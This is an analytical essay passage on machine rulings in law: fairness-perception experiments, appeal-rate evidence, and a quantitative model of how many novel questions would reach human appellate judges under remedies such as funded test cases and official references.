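Most experiments measure opinions about fairness. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia gave 1,710 Americans one of three stories about a man who loses a claim over a $2,500 camera, fails to get bail, or receives the maximum sentence for manslaughter. Some participants read that a person had made the decision, and others that an algorithm had. Those who read about the algorithm rated the procedure 0.47 points less fair on average, on a seven-point scale. In a second experiment, which used only the bail story and had 5,086 participants, the gap was 0.58 points.

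In the second experiment, giving the man a hearing raised the fairness rating by 0.29 points, and making the decision easy to understand raised it by 0.30. Neither effect clearly differed between human and machine judges. If the two effects are additive, a machine that offered both would seem about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. Participants also rated qualities such as accuracy and thoroughness, but Chen and colleagues did not ask them whether the man should appeal.

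Even token human involvement can improve the ratings. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two later experiments, with 7,651 participants, in which a person reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and made the final decision. The fairness gap disappeared even when the review was minimal, although it closed only partly among Black liberals. The researchers warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed system look legitimate. The experiments tested review before a decision rather than appeal after it, but if merely having human appellate judges had the same effect, losing parties might accept more of the machine's rulings, and the judges would see fewer of them.

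In *Assessing and Suing an Algorithm* (2023), Treyger, Taylor and colleagues asked 5,000 Americans what they would do about an unfavourable hiring decision and a mistaken decision on unemployment benefits. Among those who thought the benefits decision unfair, 87% said they would be likely to complain or appeal if an algorithm had made it, compared with 80% if a person had. For the hiring decision, the shares were 49% and 46%, too close to count as a real difference.

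These percentages understate the gap, because many more people thought the algorithm unfair. For the benefits decision, 70% of those who read about an algorithm called the process unfair, compared with 42% of those who read about a person. If only people who see unfairness would appeal, about 61% of the algorithm group and 33% of the person group would be likely to challenge the decision.

People who actually lose a decision appeal much less often than the survey participants said they would. Patients and their doctors appealed only 11.5% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024, for example, though some of them may have agreed with the refusal. Saying you would appeal involves no forms, fees or deadlines. The survey also told participants that the benefits decision was wrong, but the woman with the store card would have to work out for herself that the machine's answer was open to doubt.

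Losers may also care less than winners about who made the decision. *Thumbs Up or Down* found across eleven studies that consumers react less positively to favorable decisions made by an algorithm than by a person, but that the difference is smaller for unfavorable decisions.

Willingness to use a machine is a poor guide to satisfaction with its rulings. *Ruled by robots* (Chugunova and Luhan, 2024) reports that in an online experiment about redistributing money, more than 60% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person as the decision-maker, yet they rated people's decisions more favourably. Price can matter more than either willingness or satisfaction. In a survey that Brookings describes in *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, 61% chose the algorithm when it was cheaper or offered a greater benefit, compared with 43% when it was equal to a human. People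 also tended to stay with whichever decision-maker they started with, especially if it was an algorithm. If every dispute began with a machine, this tendency could keep many losers from appealing, although participants chose a human more often as the stakes rose.

There is some evidence on actual appeals, but it comes from judges who use AI as an assistant. One of the British judges imagined an experiment in which half the judges had AI help and researchers compared how often their decisions went to appeal. Others objected that it might take "500 years to generate enough data". In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe a similar experiment that had already begun in Pakistan in 2024. They randomly assigned 1,559 trial judges to groups, gave most of the judges an AI assistant and training in using it, and compared districts with larger and smaller shares of these judges.

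Districts with more of the trained judges resolved more cases, and their appeal rates fell slightly. The average was about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. Where a fifth of a district's judges had the assistant and the training, the estimated rate fell by about 0.17 per 1,000. That is less than 1% of the average, and the estimate was of borderline statistical significance. People still made every decision, so the result is weak evidence of how litigants would respond to a machine's ruling. Mehmood and colleagues could count only appeals within the district courts, because High Court reviews and reversals may take years to appear.

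The trial shows that the number of appeals can rise while the appeal rate falls. In a district with that share of trained judges, the courts resolved an estimated 1,848 more cases a year, compared with an average of about 29,200. Even at the slightly lower appeal rate, that implies roughly 30 more appeals a year.

### How many new questions would reach the judges

The formula N × v × a × m gives a rough estimate of the number of appellate decisions in novel disputes. N is the number of first rulings, v is the share of those that raise a new question, a is the share of those that the loser appeals, and m is the share of those appeals that judges decide on the merits.

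Suppose machines give a million rulings a year and 1,000 of them raise a new question. If losers appeal 15% of those and human judges decide 61% of the appeals, as Farole and Cohen found for American civil trials, the judges will decide about 92. If losers appeal only 1%, the judges will decide about 6.

Nobody has measured the share of rulings that raise a new question, so the 1,000 is an assumption. The appeal rate for novel disputes could be higher than the overall rate if open questions attract repeat players and their lawyers, or lower if losing parties don't notice the questions. At a 5% appeal rate, judges would decide about 31 of the 1,000 disputes. They might decide some on another ground or issue an opinion that doesn't bind later courts. If either happened half the time, the 92 decisions would produce 46 precedents and the 6 would produce 3.

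Even at the 15% rate, only 92 of the 1,000 rulings get an appellate decision, so the fair baseline for a machine system is 92 decisions rather than 1,000.

Cheap rulings could also increase N. If the appeal rate fell from 15% to 1%, machines would have to rule on fifteen times as many novel disputes to produce the same number of appeals. That is conceivable where most claims never reach a judge, but many of those claims go undefended. If a borrower never mentions the forgotten transfer, the machine is unlikely to consider it unless it checks the payment history itself.

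### When the same question comes up again

One appeal can settle a question for everyone, so it matters how often each question recurs. If a question arises in n cases and each loser independently appeals with probability a, the chance of at least one appeal is 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ.

| Appeal rate | Question arises in 10 cases | In 100 cases | In 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 80% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
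| 5% | 40% | 99% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Some of these appeals will end before a decision. If judges decide 61% of them and the appeal rate is 1%, a question that arises in 100 cases has a 46% chance of receiving at least one appellate decision, and a question that arises in ten cases has a 6% chance.

The harm from a lower appeal rate therefore depends on how many of the 1,000 novel rulings concern each question. If 10 questions each arise in 100 cases, a fall in the appeal rate from 15% to 1% reduces the number of questions appealed at least once from 10 to about 6. If 100 questions each arise in 10 cases, the number falls from about 80 to about 10.

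Rare questions may eventually reach human appellate judges. At a 1% appeal rate, a question that arises ten times a year will first be appealed after about ten years, on average.

These calculations assume that each loser decides independently, but the same obstacle often stops all of them. Every borrower with a forgotten transfer might get the same notice, which doesn't mention that the point is open, and face the same cost of appealing. Suppose that notices omit nine open questions out of ten, so nobody appeals on those, and that 10% of losers appeal on the tenth. The average appeal rate is still 1%, but the average chance that a question arising in 100 cases is appealed at least once falls from 63% to 10%. For the omitted questions, the chance stays at zero however many cases there are. For any given average, the more the appeal rate varies between questions, the fewer questions reach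 the judges.

Machine rulings could make this worse by being consistent. Human judges sometimes disagree about an unsettled rule, and a borrower who hears that someone else won on the same facts has reason to think her own ruling was wrong. She would not have that reason if a machine gave every borrower the same answer.

A shared obstacle can also affect the share of appeals that judges decide, m. If a finance company forgave the debt of every borrower who appealed over a forgotten transfer, m would be zero for that question however many people appealed. The Australian government did something similar when it recalculated Madeleine Masterton's Robodebt as zero before the court could rule.

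A trade union or a news story can also help by prompting many people to appeal on the same point. This helps little when no organisation or journalist has noticed the question.

### What each remedy would change

The main remedies work on different parts of the estimate, and each relies on someone different to notice that a question is new.

| Remedy | What it changes | Who has to notice the question |
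|---|---|---|
| Cheaper appeals | The appeal rate for all rulings | The loser |
| Funded test cases | The appeal rate and the share decided, for chosen questions | The funder |
| References by an official | Adds decisions without an appeal | The official, or someone who tells the official |
| Random sampling | Finds questions for an official or a funder | A trained reader |

Subsidizing appeals is the least precise way to bring new questions to human judges. If a subsidy raised the appeal rate from 1% to 3% across all one million rulings, judges would decide about 18 novel disputes instead of 6, but parties would file 30,000 appeals instead of 10,000. That is more than 1,600 extra appeals for each extra novel dispute decided. At $2,000 per appeal, the subsidy would cost $60 million a year.

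Raising the appeal rate only for novel disputes would be far more efficient. If the machine notified losers when it found no binding authority on a point, and this raised the appeal rate for the 1,000 novel rulings to 15%, judges would again make about 92 decisions, with only 140 extra appeals. But the machine would have to detect the lack of authority, and losers would still need the money and a reason to appeal.

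A funder needs only one suitable borrower for each question, so ten test cases on ten questions would produce about six decisions at the usual rate. That is as many as a 1% appeal rate produces from all 1,000 novel rulings. If the funder offered the insurance that Avraham and Rosen-Zvi propose, the borrower could afford to refuse a settlement, and judges would decide a larger share. The funder can also remove, for that one borrower, the obstacles that stop everyone else. But a union or charity will choose questions that matter to its members or donors, and the finance company could fund its own test case with facts that favour lenders.

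An official who made ten references a year, about the most that the Dutch procurator general makes, would give judges more new questions than private appeals would at the 1% rate. But the official would have to be independent of the department that runs the machine, and would have to learn of the questions before referring them.

Random sampling could bring such questions to the official's attention, but slowly. About 85 decisions are lost when the appeal rate falls from 15% to 1%. If one ruling in 1,000 is novel, readers would have to review about 85,000 rulings to replace them, even if every question they found led to a decision. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten novel rulings, enough for a first list that the official could refer to the judges.
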